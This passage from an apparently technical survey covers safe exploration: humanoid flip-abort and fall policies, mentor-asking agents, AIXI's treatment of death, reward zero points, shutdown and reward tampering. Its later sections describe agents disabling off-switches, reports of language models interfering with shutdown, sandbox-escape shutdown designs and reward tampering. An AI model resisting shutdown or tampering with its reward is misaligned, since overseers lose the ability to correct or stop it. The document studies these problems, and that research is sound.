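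Researchers have since returned to learned recovery. *SLowRL* (2026) used a recovery policy while adjusting a jump and a trot on a real Unitree Go2, with almost no safety violations. But this protection depends on how well the recovery policy works. In one simulation in *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), 8.7% of the recovery policy's interventions ended in a fall.

### A robot that can abandon a flip

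Humanoid robots have further to fall, and their heads and hands are fragile. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid called LimX Oli to do a side flip and gave it two backup policies. The abort policy tries to land the robot on its feet, while the protective-fall policy lets it fall but shields its head and hands.

Two learned predictors run 50 times a second. One estimates the chance that the robot will avoid falling during the next second if it continues the flip, and the other estimates the same chance if it aborts. The robot continues if the first estimate is above 0.2. Otherwise, it aborts if the second estimate is above 0.87 and takes the protective fall if it isn't. For example, if the estimates are 0.15 and 0.9, the robot aborts and tries to land on its feet. If the second estimate then drops to 0.6, it switches to the protective fall, but it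 can't return to the flip.

The right choice of policy depends on what would have happened under each one. A simulator can generate training data for these predictors by returning to the same moment in mid-air and trying every policy, but a person watching the robot could hardly supply it. In these simulations, the system reduced the share of flips in which Oli hit its head from 15.5% to 1.1%, while the share of completed flips fell only from 80.7% to 79.2%.

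On the real robot, the flip's predictor classified all 13 test flips correctly, including five failures. The researchers then ran the whole system 18 times, with a higher threshold so that the robot would give up more often. In 15 of these trials, the policy in control at the end achieved its aim. The robot landed on its feet in nine of the ten trials that ended in an abort, and the protective fall worked in four out of six. These samples are too small to give precise success rates.

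Ju and colleagues also trained a single policy with a penalty for damage. In simulation, the Unitree G1, another humanoid, hit its head in 27.7% of front flips without protection, 24.0% with the best penalty and 1.6% with the full system. The single policies learned something about how to fall, but not when to give up the flip. In the Atari games, agents trained with penalties alone also still had some catastrophes, though their main problem was forgetting.

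In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) also used the G1 to test whether a humanoid can still stop safely. They trained two estimators and let the robot attempt a stop only if it passed both five times in a row. In simulation, this rule allowed 31 of 797 stops that would have ended in a fall, compared with 114 when a stop had to pass each estimator only once. The five-pass rule also blocked about one in ten stops that would have worked.

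In trials on a real G1, the robot failed to stop safely in 28 of 30 attempts during the motion that the estimators had rated most dangerous. However, the researchers hadn't recorded the robot's posture and inferred the falls from the estimators' own output, so the result is weaker evidence that the estimators were right.

The estimators did better on unfamiliar movements without information about the robot's arms. With a threshold that kept 95% of the good stops, one of them missed 15.3% of falls instead of 18.4%. It had probably learned patterns in the arm data that held only for the movements it had trained on. Removing information about the waist as well made it worse. A safety critic needs the information about the body that is relevant to the danger, but additional information can make it less accurate.

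### What the engineers supplied

In *SafeFall* (2025), Meng, Liu and colleagues separated engineering from learning unusually clearly. They simulated 81,920 episodes in which pushes, slips, sensor errors and other faults disturbed a G1 humanoid robot. A predictor learned to recognise when a fall had become unavoidable, and a separate policy learned how to land. The engineers decided what counted as damage. In the training penalty, they weighted the force on each body part partly according to its replacement cost, using 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso.

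The robot learned to protect its head without being told how. It braced with its elbows, flipped its hands upward and sometimes turned its waist through 180 degrees, which no human could do. In simulation, it hit its head or hands in 0.7% of falls, compared with 56% when its motors merely resisted the movement. On the real robot, the peak impulse was 22.1% lower than when the motors merely resisted.

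The penalty works somewhat like pain, with the head and hands by far the most sensitive parts. But the robot received it only in the simulator. The real G1 receives no measurements of contact force, so a blow to the head causes no penalty. Unlike a person, the robot would not learn from a bad landing unless its engineers noticed the damage and retrained it.

The other systems divide the work in much the same way. Long and colleagues defined a fall as a body height below 36 cm or a tilt of more than about 46 degrees, and Ju and colleagues defined it as any part except the feet touching the ground. The systems learn the link between such an event and the moments before it, which would be very hard to write by hand for a robot upside down in mid-air. Engineers also keep some protection outside the learned system. *ReLoco* (2026) reports 47 trials in which a humanoid was kicked. The robot's built-in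 hardware protection activated in eight of them, and it fell in 34 of the others and got up by itself every time.

A hand-written definition of harm can omit some kinds of damage. If Oli landed on its feet hard enough to crack a gear in its ankle, its predictors would classify the landing as safe. The penalty in *SafeFall* would be more likely to register the damage, because Meng and colleagues added a load limit for every joint, taken from the robot's specifications.

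## An agent that asks a mentor before risky actions

The humanoid robots practised falling in a simulator, where falls couldn't damage their real bodies. An agent without a simulator has to first encounter some dangers in the real world. If it can't tell a danger from an opportunity, no learning algorithm can guarantee that it will do well, but it could ask a mentor who can tell them apart.

### Heaven or Hell

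In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the basic difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, left and right. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and nothing in the agent's experience indicates which is which. Suppose the agent picks left with probability p. It then ends up in Hell with probability p if Hell is on the left, and with probability 1 - p if Hell is on the right. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so in at least one of the two worlds the agent does no better than tossing a coin. More intelligence wouldn't help, because both worlds look the same until the agent has chosen.

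Most theorists avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, for example because someone resets the agent after each attempt or because it can always get back to where it was. Others compare the agent only with the best it could still do from where it is now. An agent in Hell performs perfectly by that standard, because no other action available there would be better.

### Agents that try everything

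An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected reward approaches the best it could still get from where it is. Even this lenient standard is dangerous to meet, because Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a dangerous world will, with probability 1, destroy or incapacitate such an agent.

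The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every computable plan in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the situation is arriving at a cliff and the plan is to drive along the edge, and the agent does this ten times and then never again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but would have given maximal reward forever after the eleventh drive. In that environment the agent never gets close to the best it could do, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to keep driving along the edge, and if every drive has the same small chance of destroying it, one of them eventually will.

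The agent avoids destruction only if the cliff becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated when it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They accept that this word suits a person or an autopilot better than a chess program, which never had that ability. The theorem also assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found such reward could stop exploring.

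One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. AIXI can also stop testing a possibility without ruling it out. In one example, a simplified AIXI can either get half a point per step or test an action that might one day start giving a full point. If a test fails at step 100, the agent estimates a chance of about 1% that the action will ever give the full point, and never tests it again. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for it to stop exploring.

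### Survival as a product

If the agent can't safely find out for itself which actions are harmful, someone else has to tell it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the agent a mentor in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, the agent observes its situation and either acts on its own or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances at each step.

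Small risks compound over many steps. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe. To have a 99% chance, it would need to be about 99.999% safe at each step. The agent never observes these probabilities, only whether a catastrophe happened. Everything it learns about danger comes from the mentor.

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. As the number of steps, T, grows, both regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks the mentor should shrink to zero. An agent that always asked would have no regret but would never become self-sufficient. Regret can shrink as T grows because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful when it is larger.

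To ask less often, the agent has to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, meaning that knowledge carries over between similar situations. Each situation is a list of n numbers, and |x - x'| is the distance between situations x and x'. If the agent is in x and copies what the mentor did in x', its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's chance in x by at most L × |x - x'|, where L is a constant. Suppose the mentor has shown a robot how to drive down a 10-degree ramp, and L is 0.02 per degree. On an 11-degree ramp, the same action is at most 2 percentage points less safe than what the mentor would do there. On a 30-degree ramp, it could be up to 40 points less safe, so the robot should ask.

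This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a vanishing fraction of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They place the situations on a line of length 1 and divide it into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and which one is safe varies from section to section without any pattern.

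Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It never asks in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it guesses on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on half of them. If L is 1, each wrong guess has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving all 450,000.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern the agent could learn. The agent must know a class of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and the class can't be so flexible that it would fit any set of answers. Mathematicians measure this flexibility by the VC dimension or the Littlestone dimension. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough, and so is a finite VC dimension if the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places.

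The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that would have answered differently from the mentor, which limits the number of mistakes. Before acting, the agent also finds the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take, and asks the mentor if that situation is too different from the current one. This limits how dangerous any single mistake can be. With both parts in place, regret and the rate of asking shrink to zero. The Atari blocker had to learn to recognize danger, but this check only tests whether the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation.

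### High reward without a second chance

An agent that only has to survive may achieve little else. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward in a world where actions can have permanent effects and the agent is never reset. Regret here is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same point and each faces the consequences of its own actions. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, this regret grows at every later step.

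The proof has three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. The first takes an algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's choices when it receives the right answer after every step, and converts it into one that asks the mentor only at random steps. The second adds the check for unfamiliar situations, so that the algorithm avoids catastrophe. The third shows that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

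The last reduction is possible because the algorithm avoids catastrophe under every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. One such definition, roughly, counts an action as a catastrophe if it takes the agent off the path the mentor would probably have followed. An agent that hardly ever leaves this path reaches situations similar to the mentor's, acts similarly in them and collects similar reward.

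Both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than time. If we ignore constants and logarithms, they grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is again how many numbers describe a situation. When n is 1, this is T^0.75, so the agent asks about 1,000 questions in 10,000 steps, or one step in ten, and about a million in 100 million steps, or one in a hundred. It asks less and less often but never stops altogether. Its regret, the total reward it loses by not being the mentor, also keeps rising, but the average loss per step falls towards zero.

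These figures get much worse as situations become more complicated. Over 100 million steps, the agent asks about 43% of the time if n is 10 and 99% if n is 1,000. A camera image contains far more than 1,000 numbers, so a robot that sees through a camera would gain almost nothing from the algorithm unless the danger could be described with far fewer numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" in such cases and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

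### Doing better than the mentor

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) had already proved a guarantee of this kind for smaller worlds. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about a world that has finitely many states and actions. It can delegate any step to an advisor, who never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would avoid that action under any remaining hypothesis, and delegates if so.

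With this approach, the agent can solve one form of Heaven or Hell by delegating once to its advisor. Suppose one action gives a point per step and the other ends all reward, and the agent has two hypotheses about which action does which. Each action is fatal under one of the hypotheses, so the agent lets the advisor act. If the advisor takes the left-hand action, the agent discards the hypothesis in which that action is fatal and can then act alone.

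Kosoy's agent can eventually do better than its advisor, whereas the later theorem guarantees only that the agent will match its mentor. Kosoy's agent also needs much less help. The number of delegations grows like the fourth root of the number of steps the agent plans ahead. For 100 million steps, the fourth root is 100, although a long list of hypotheses makes the actual number of delegations much larger. But the method requires someone to be able to list every state, and Plaut and colleagues object that a real agent never sees exactly the same state twice.

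Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that can work in any computable world. It hands control to its mentor more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid with traps, and gave it a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and deferred on only 6.7% of steps. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is safe, but when it acts on its own judgement, it can still generalise badly and destroy itself.

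### Assuming the worst

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) tried to make the agent's own choices safer. AIXI averages over all its hypotheses about the world, but their pessimistic agent considers only the most probable ones, enough to make up, for example, 99% of the total weight. It scores each plan by the worst result any of these hypotheses predicts and follows the plan with the best score. It asks its mentor if every plan scores zero, or if a random sample of its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do much better.

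The agent eventually collects at least as much reward as its mentor, while asking for help less and less often. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause a given kind of event before its mentor does. The designers don't have to describe the event, or even know which one to worry about.

The proof relies on a variant of the true hypothesis. In the anvil example, the variant makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis until the anvil lands on the computer, then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes before then can favor one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. If the true hypothesis has 60% of the weight and the variant is ten bits longer, the variant has about 0.06%.

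That is too little to make much difference to AIXI's average. A 99% pessimistic agent could leave the twin out as well. But a 99.99% pessimistic agent has to include it, because the hypotheses it leaves out together have less than 0.01% of the weight. So it gives dropping the anvil a score of zero, without needing to work out what would really happen to its thinking, and either does something else or asks the mentor.

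The agent also considers a hypothesis in which opening a new door leads to disaster, so it tends to leave harmless new actions to its mentor too. When an event takes longer to describe, the hypothesis that it leads to disaster is also longer, and the agent must be more pessimistic to avoid the event. The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar territory. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth one point and an action worth half a point, the agent learns to favour the better one. The greatest practical obstacle is computation, because the method is feasible only for very simple sets of hypotheses.

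Unlike the people who blocked moves in Atari games, a mentor of this kind doesn't have to recognise danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that someone watching an agent may not notice that a complicated series of actions will lead to disaster, even if they would never have acted that way themselves.

### When there is nobody to ask

Mentors are expensive, and some agents will have to go without one for a while. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing, which always earns zero reward. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations. It tries this policy in moderately unfamiliar ones, stops using it wherever the results are clearly bad, and does nothing in very unfamiliar ones.

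They prove that this caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts on the first step, however strange the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. They also prove that if every situation is very strange, even a cautious agent has no safe way to find out whether acting would be worthwhile. But if the situations come from a fixed distribution, the cautious agent's average regret per step falls to zero.

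Doing nothing is usually safe for a coding agent, but not for a humanoid robot in the middle of a flip. Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that their model has no true traps, since a long enough run can make up for any single loss, so their result applies more to recoverable damage than to fatal damage.

### What the theorems assume about the agent

None of these agents needs a model of itself. A robot holding the anvil over its own computer for the first time would ask its mentor what to do, because its records contain nothing similar, and the mentor would put the anvil down. This is good evidence that the anvil problem is mostly a trap problem, but only under assumptions that some kinds of self-damage would violate.

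The mentor has to know about the danger. If the mentor's own policy has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the agent's chance approaches 90% at best under the 2024 guarantee. The pessimistic agent waits for its mentor to go first, which doesn't protect it from a danger the mentor fails to recognize. For example, a mentor who has never heard of the corrosive gas may drive the robot into it, and the robot will learn to do the same.

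A dangerous situation also has to look unfamiliar to the agent. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent observes its whole state and can measure distances in a description that places similar risks close together. In their example, if a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray were much more dangerous than a 3 mm one, a good description would have to place the two far apart. A coding agent often has this problem, because a stray space in a delete command can make it remove its working directory instead of a temporary folder. Reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem.

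The agent can notice gradual damage because it compares its current situation with those in which it asked for help, not with the previous step. A slowly warming motor will eventually seem unfamiliar, but only if the agent observes the motor's temperature.

The theorems also assume that the learning algorithm keeps running as designed. In the mathematics, the agent's records, weights and familiarity check are outside the world, so no action can change them. A real agent might keep the mentor's past answers in a file. If an accident deletes some of them, the agent finds more situations unfamiliar and asks more often, which is inconvenient but safe. If the accident adds a false record that the mentor once deleted the working directory, the agent may delete the directory without asking.

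The mentor could still prevent this by objecting to the action that would corrupt the file, if the action looked unfamiliar enough for the agent to ask first. An agent that writes to the file every few minutes probably wouldn't ask. Once the false record is in the file, the guarantees no longer apply, and the mentor can't correct a mistake that the agent doesn't ask about.

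## An agent for which death is worth zero reward

The pessimistic agent refuses to drop the anvil because one of its hypotheses predicts zero reward forever afterwards. But zero is a bad result only if staying alive is worth more. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) showed that the same agent will protect itself or seek death depending on whether its rewards are positive or negative.

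### Death as missing probability

Some of the programs that AIXI averages over stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The probabilities AIXI assigns to all possible next observations can therefore add up to less than one. Suppose its robot steps off a kerb, and AIXI assigns 70% to seeing the far pavement and 25% to seeing a car brake. The other 5% belongs to programs that predict nothing.

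Martin and colleagues interpret this 5% as the chance that the agent dies. After a history h and an action a, the chance of death is

L(h, a) = 1 - Σ P(e | h, a)

where the sum runs over every possible e, the next observation together with its reward. AIXI chooses each action after receiving an observation, so if none arrives, it never acts again.

Death could also be defined as a permanent state in which the agent receives the same observation and the same reward forever, whatever it does. Martin and colleagues proved that if this reward is zero, a reward-maximising agent behaves the same way under both definitions. To value an action, the agent multiplies the probability of each possible next observation by the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what follows, then adds up the results. A missing observation adds nothing to this total, and neither does a death state with a 5% probability,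 because 5% × 0 is 0. Each policy therefore has the same value under both definitions.

So an agent can allow for its own death without representing a body or a computer, as long as some of its programs stop producing output after the fatal actions. This weakens the claim that AIXI can't take account of the end of its own thinking. But AIXI still has to find out which actions are fatal, and the value of zero comes from the mathematics rather than from a judgement of how bad death is.

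### Moving the zero point

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.3 per step and has a discount of 0.9, so each reward counts for 10% less than the one before. If it stays alive, its future is worth

0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9² + ... = 0.3/(1 - 0.9) = 3

The robot earns 0.3 per step, so its future is worth 0.3/(1 - 0.9) = 3. Death is worth 0, so the robot avoids it. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, the robot earns -0.7 per step and its future is worth -0.7/(1 - 0.9) = -7. Death is still worth 0, so it is now worth more to the robot than living, although the robot's task hasn't changed.

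Subtracting a constant is harmless when every plan lasts the same length of time, because every plan loses the same amount. But here, a plan that ends in death avoids the deduction. If the designers had written death into the model as a state and subtracted 1 there too, death would be worth -10, and living would still be better by 3.

Martin and colleagues proved two theorems about an agent that knows its environment. An action a that is certain to kill the agent immediately, written L(h, a) = 1, has value V(a) = 0. If no reward is below zero, the agent never takes such an action when some other action has a value above zero. If every reward is below zero, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available, because every action that might leave it alive has a value below zero.

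With rewards between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and with rewards between -1 and 0 it is the best. Hutter had earlier suggested that AIXI might kill itself if its teachers led it to expect a wonderful afterlife. These theorems show that a poorly chosen reward scale is enough to make it do so. They cover only certain death, though, and an agent with positive rewards may still risk its life for a large reward.

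### What AIXI learns by surviving

AIXI doesn't know its environment, and surviving can mislead it. Suppose crossing a road has a 1% chance of killing the robot each time. Every risky hypothesis like this has a safe twin that predicts the same observations but rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Each time the robot survives a crossing, the risky hypothesis loses 1% of its weight relative to the twin.

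If the two hypotheses start with equal weight, the risky one has about 27% of their combined weight after 100 crossings and less than 0.005% after 1,000, even though the next crossing is as dangerous as the first. Near misses don't correct the mistake, because the safe hypothesis predicts the same near misses. Only the robot's death would favour the risky hypothesis, and AIXI can't learn from that.

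Martin and colleagues proved that in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of L(h, a) approaches zero along the path it actually follows. This partly supports Bensinger, who argued that AIXI would give very little probability to a permanent blackout. But the result doesn't extend to actions AIXI has never tried. If it has always stayed back from a cliff, the hypothesis that jumping is fatal and the matching hypothesis that jumping is safe have made identical predictions, so AIXI has no reason to reject the first. The theorem is therefore more worrying for dangers the robot faces every day than for actions it has never tried, such as dropping an anvil.

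### Missing probability as ignorance

A program can also stop producing output because it is stuck in an endless calculation, which has nothing to do with the agent being destroyed. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the chance of death. They suggest interpreting it as ignorance about what happens next. One cautious approach is to assume that the missing probability leads to the worst possible future.

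If zero is the lowest possible reward, this rule gives every policy the same value as treating death as zero. With other rewards, the results can differ. In one of their examples, an agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1, or a risky one that gives 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent first. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the next, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If death is worth zero, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe one. Under the worst-case rule, the agent takes the risk, because the risky policy is worth 4/3. The value is higher because the lowest reward in this world is 1 and the agent counts on getting at least that forever.

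The worst-case rule solves the problem of the added constant. If the walking robot's rewards can range from 0 to 1, subtracting 1 from each reward lowers the value of its worst possible future from 0 to -10. Its ordinary future is worth -7, so it still has no reason to seek death. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. An agent could instead ignore the silent programs and rescale the rest, and it would then never expect its observations to stop.

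### Why comparisons leave the zero point open

A reward model trained on comparisons has the same problem. If two clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the model's prediction, so the model fits the raters' choices equally well whether each step alive is worth 3 or -7.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on people's comparisons of one- to two-second clips. They called the zero point of the learned rewards "underdetermined" and shifted the rewards to average zero. If death had also counted as zero, an agent that expected below-average rewards would have gained by dying.

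The researchers avoided this by removing the endings. When a simulated robot fell over, its run continued, and the agent had to learn a penalty instead. Atari games restarted without any signal to the agent that it had died. Endings reveal information about the task, and the researchers wanted human feedback to be the agent's only guide. They told raters to treat a clip that showed the agent dying as "definitely bad", but to treat a clip that began after its death as average play.

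*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a simple grid task in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, which ends the task, so it should hurry. If the learned reward is 2 points too high at each step, the agent gains 1 point per step and earns the most by never reaching the goal. In grid tasks with endings, the usual method of learning from comparisons performed "catastrophically poorly" unless the researchers corrected for this problem.

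One remedy, described in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), is to add steps with zero reward after the end of a run. Suppose one clip shows five steps of walking at 0.3 each, and another shows two such steps followed by a fatal fall and three steps of zero. The totals are 1.5 and 0.6, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first clip about 71% of the time. If the model's reward for every living step were 1 lower, the totals would be -3.5 and -1.4, and it would predict about 11%. Because these predictions differ, the raters' choices show which version is right.

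The remedy needs clips in which something ends, and a careful agent may not produce any, so researchers sometimes have to add them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) added 50 pairs of clips with artificial labels to each of two datasets to offset the problem.

Adding a constant to the reward does no harm if a reward model gives a language model one score per complete reply, since every reply gets the same extra amount. It would matter for an agent that receives a score at every step and can decide when to stop.

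### Learned rewards that favour an early end

The same fault has appeared in systems that learn from demonstrations. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier estimates the probability D that a move came from an expert rather than the learner, and the learner earns reward for moves that look like the expert's. One common reward is -log(1 - D), which is always positive, and another is log(D), which is always negative. Once a run ends, the learner receives nothing more, so the ending is worth zero.

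Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* how much this matters. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends if it falls, and fixed D at 0.5 for every move, so the classifier contained no information about the expert. With the positive reward, the robot received about 0.69 per step for staying up, and it reached roughly a third of the expert's score. The same kind of reward failed completely on a simulated arm that had to reach or push a block, even with 600 human demonstrations, because finishing the task would have stopped the arm from collecting more reward.

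They had the classifier also learn a reward for the state after an episode ends. Ending the episode becomes attractive if experts often reach that state and unattractive if they rarely do. With this change, the arm learned both tasks.

But a single learned value for the end of a run can't distinguish success from death. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested several methods in a simulated room where a run ended when the agent reached the goal or touched lava. The agent reached the goal in 0% of test runs with always-positive rewards, 85% with always-negative rewards, 76% with their version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method, and 97% with the reward log(D) - log(1 - D), which can be positive or negative.

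That reward also has a zero point, which it reaches when the classifier can't tell the learner from the expert. It is negative when a move looks like the learner's. Kostrikov and colleagues had found that at the start of training, when the learner's moves are easy to recognise, it often ends its runs early to escape the negative rewards. Jena and colleagues' better results come from small grid worlds in which the expert's runs lasted about ten moves, so they may not apply to a robot that could fall at any moment.

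Programmers can test for the fault directly. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tiny tasks in which the agent can keep moving or end the run. Every reward is +1 in one task and -1 in the other, so a program that always favours ending early or always favours continuing fails one of them.

Engineers also use the zero point on purpose. In *DeepMimic* (2018), a simulated character received zero reward for the rest of the run after a fall, which discourages falling as long as staying up earns more than zero. Many simulated walkers receive a survival bonus for every time step until they fall. In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a bonus of 1 worked better than 0 or 5. Without a bonus, the character had trouble learning to walk, and with too large a bonus it learned to balance without taking a step.

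### Accepting the off-switch

An agent that values survival too highly may also resist being switched off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the example above, the robot's future is worth 3 and being switched off is worth 0, so it would give up almost 3 units of reward to disable its off switch. After its designers subtract 1 from every reward, it would press the switch itself, because its future is then worth less than 0.

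In experiments in 2025 and 2026, some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that clearer instructions often prevented this. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that avoiding shutdown doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

Moving the zero point can't make an agent both avoid the anvil and accept the off-switch, because either one ends its reward. The agent needs an evaluator that scores them differently. Christiano's Arthur could have one, since Hugh can give a low rating to dropping the anvil and a high rating to leaving the switch alone.

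Thorstad makes a similar point about a theorem by Elliott Thornley. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent keeps its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without shutdown, and presses the button itself if it prefers shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes the situation. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent that respects people's wishes might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and it could take the request as evidence that continuing would do harm. This is plausible, but the agent must already have learned to care about what people want.

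Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried to avoid relying on this by training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. In small grid worlds, their agents chose the length of a run more or less at random, then collected nearly as many coins as possible in that time. Thorstad objects that such an agent would often pass up a longer run even if it offered far more coins. It would also have no reason to avoid an accident that only shortened its run, so it would still need another evaluator to protect its hardware.

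Martin and colleagues suggested using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that gains by dying would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of making itself more and more intelligent. They accept that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be difficult.

Conitzer develops this idea by making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second choice. The AI runs inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with a shutdown button just outside. The designers make sure that any dangerous ability would be enough for the AI to get out. For example, they could set up a web page that opens the sandbox when anyone visits it, so an AI that gained unrestricted web access could immediately reach the button. The goal has to specify the button, because otherwise the AI might shut itself down destructively.

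The plan works only if the designers anticipate every dangerous ability and the AI's abilities don't improve too suddenly. People would also have to stop building stronger systems after a shutdown, and Conitzer worries that they would just strengthen the sandbox and try again.

An agent whose goal is to shut down could still keep running. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that mistakes steps towards a goal for the goal itself. If its learned reward function gives reward for each step towards shutdown, the agent may stay on indefinitely to keep collecting that reward.

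## Agents that can change their own code or evaluator

Unlike a dead agent, an agent that damages its own program may keep making choices, but make them badly. It may also break its evaluator and continue to receive high scores. The guarantees for agents with mentors don't cover this kind of harm.

### Whisky and gold

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test in which an agent can impair its own choices. The agent crosses a grid to reach a gold coin, which is worth 50 points and ends the run. It loses 1 point per step, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky, which earns 5 points but makes 90% of its moves random for the rest of the run, so it should walk around the flask. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky.

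Suppose the gold is five steps away through the flask and seven steps away around it. Walking around the flask earns 50 - 7 = 43 points. If the agent could drink and still walk straight, it would earn 5 + 50 - 5 = 50 points. But drinking makes it stagger, and if it then needs 41 steps on average to reach the gold, it earns only 5 + 50 - 41 = 14 points on average.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that learn the value of each action from experience. After each step, they move the value of the action towards a target:

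Q-learning: reward + value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + value of the next action the agent actually takes

Q-learning therefore learns the value of drinking for an agent that always makes the best move afterwards, which is 50 in the example. Sarsa learns the value for an agent that often moves at random after drinking, which is 14. So the Q-learning agent drinks, and the Sarsa agent walks around the drink.

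Leike and colleagues found this difference in practice. They trained Rainbow, an agent that combines Q-learning with a neural network, for a million steps, and it drank the whisky, which lowered its score. When they gave it Sarsa's update rule instead, it learned to avoid the whisky. A Q-learning agent also avoided the whisky when its targets included the rewards from three actual steps instead of one, presumably because those steps included some of the staggering.

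AIXI makes the same mistake as Q-learning, because its formula calculates each action's value as if AIXI will choose the best action in every later cycle. Sarsa avoids the mistake without a model of itself, by learning from what happened after it drank the whisky. But it had to get drunk to learn this, and it was sober again at the start of every run. The whisky also left its learning rule and reward intact. If the whisky had corrupted its record of the run, Sarsa couldn't have learned to avoid it this way.

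A language model might avoid whisky because it has read about drunkenness. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) prevents this by calling the flask an "item" worth 5 points and not mentioning the random moves, so the model has to discover the danger from experience.

### Which evaluator judges the future?

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that can interfere with how their reward is calculated, which the whisky doesn't affect. Reward tampering means inappropriately influencing the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or the information it receives. One of their examples is a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centre. The rats pressed it so eagerly that they forgot to eat and sleep.

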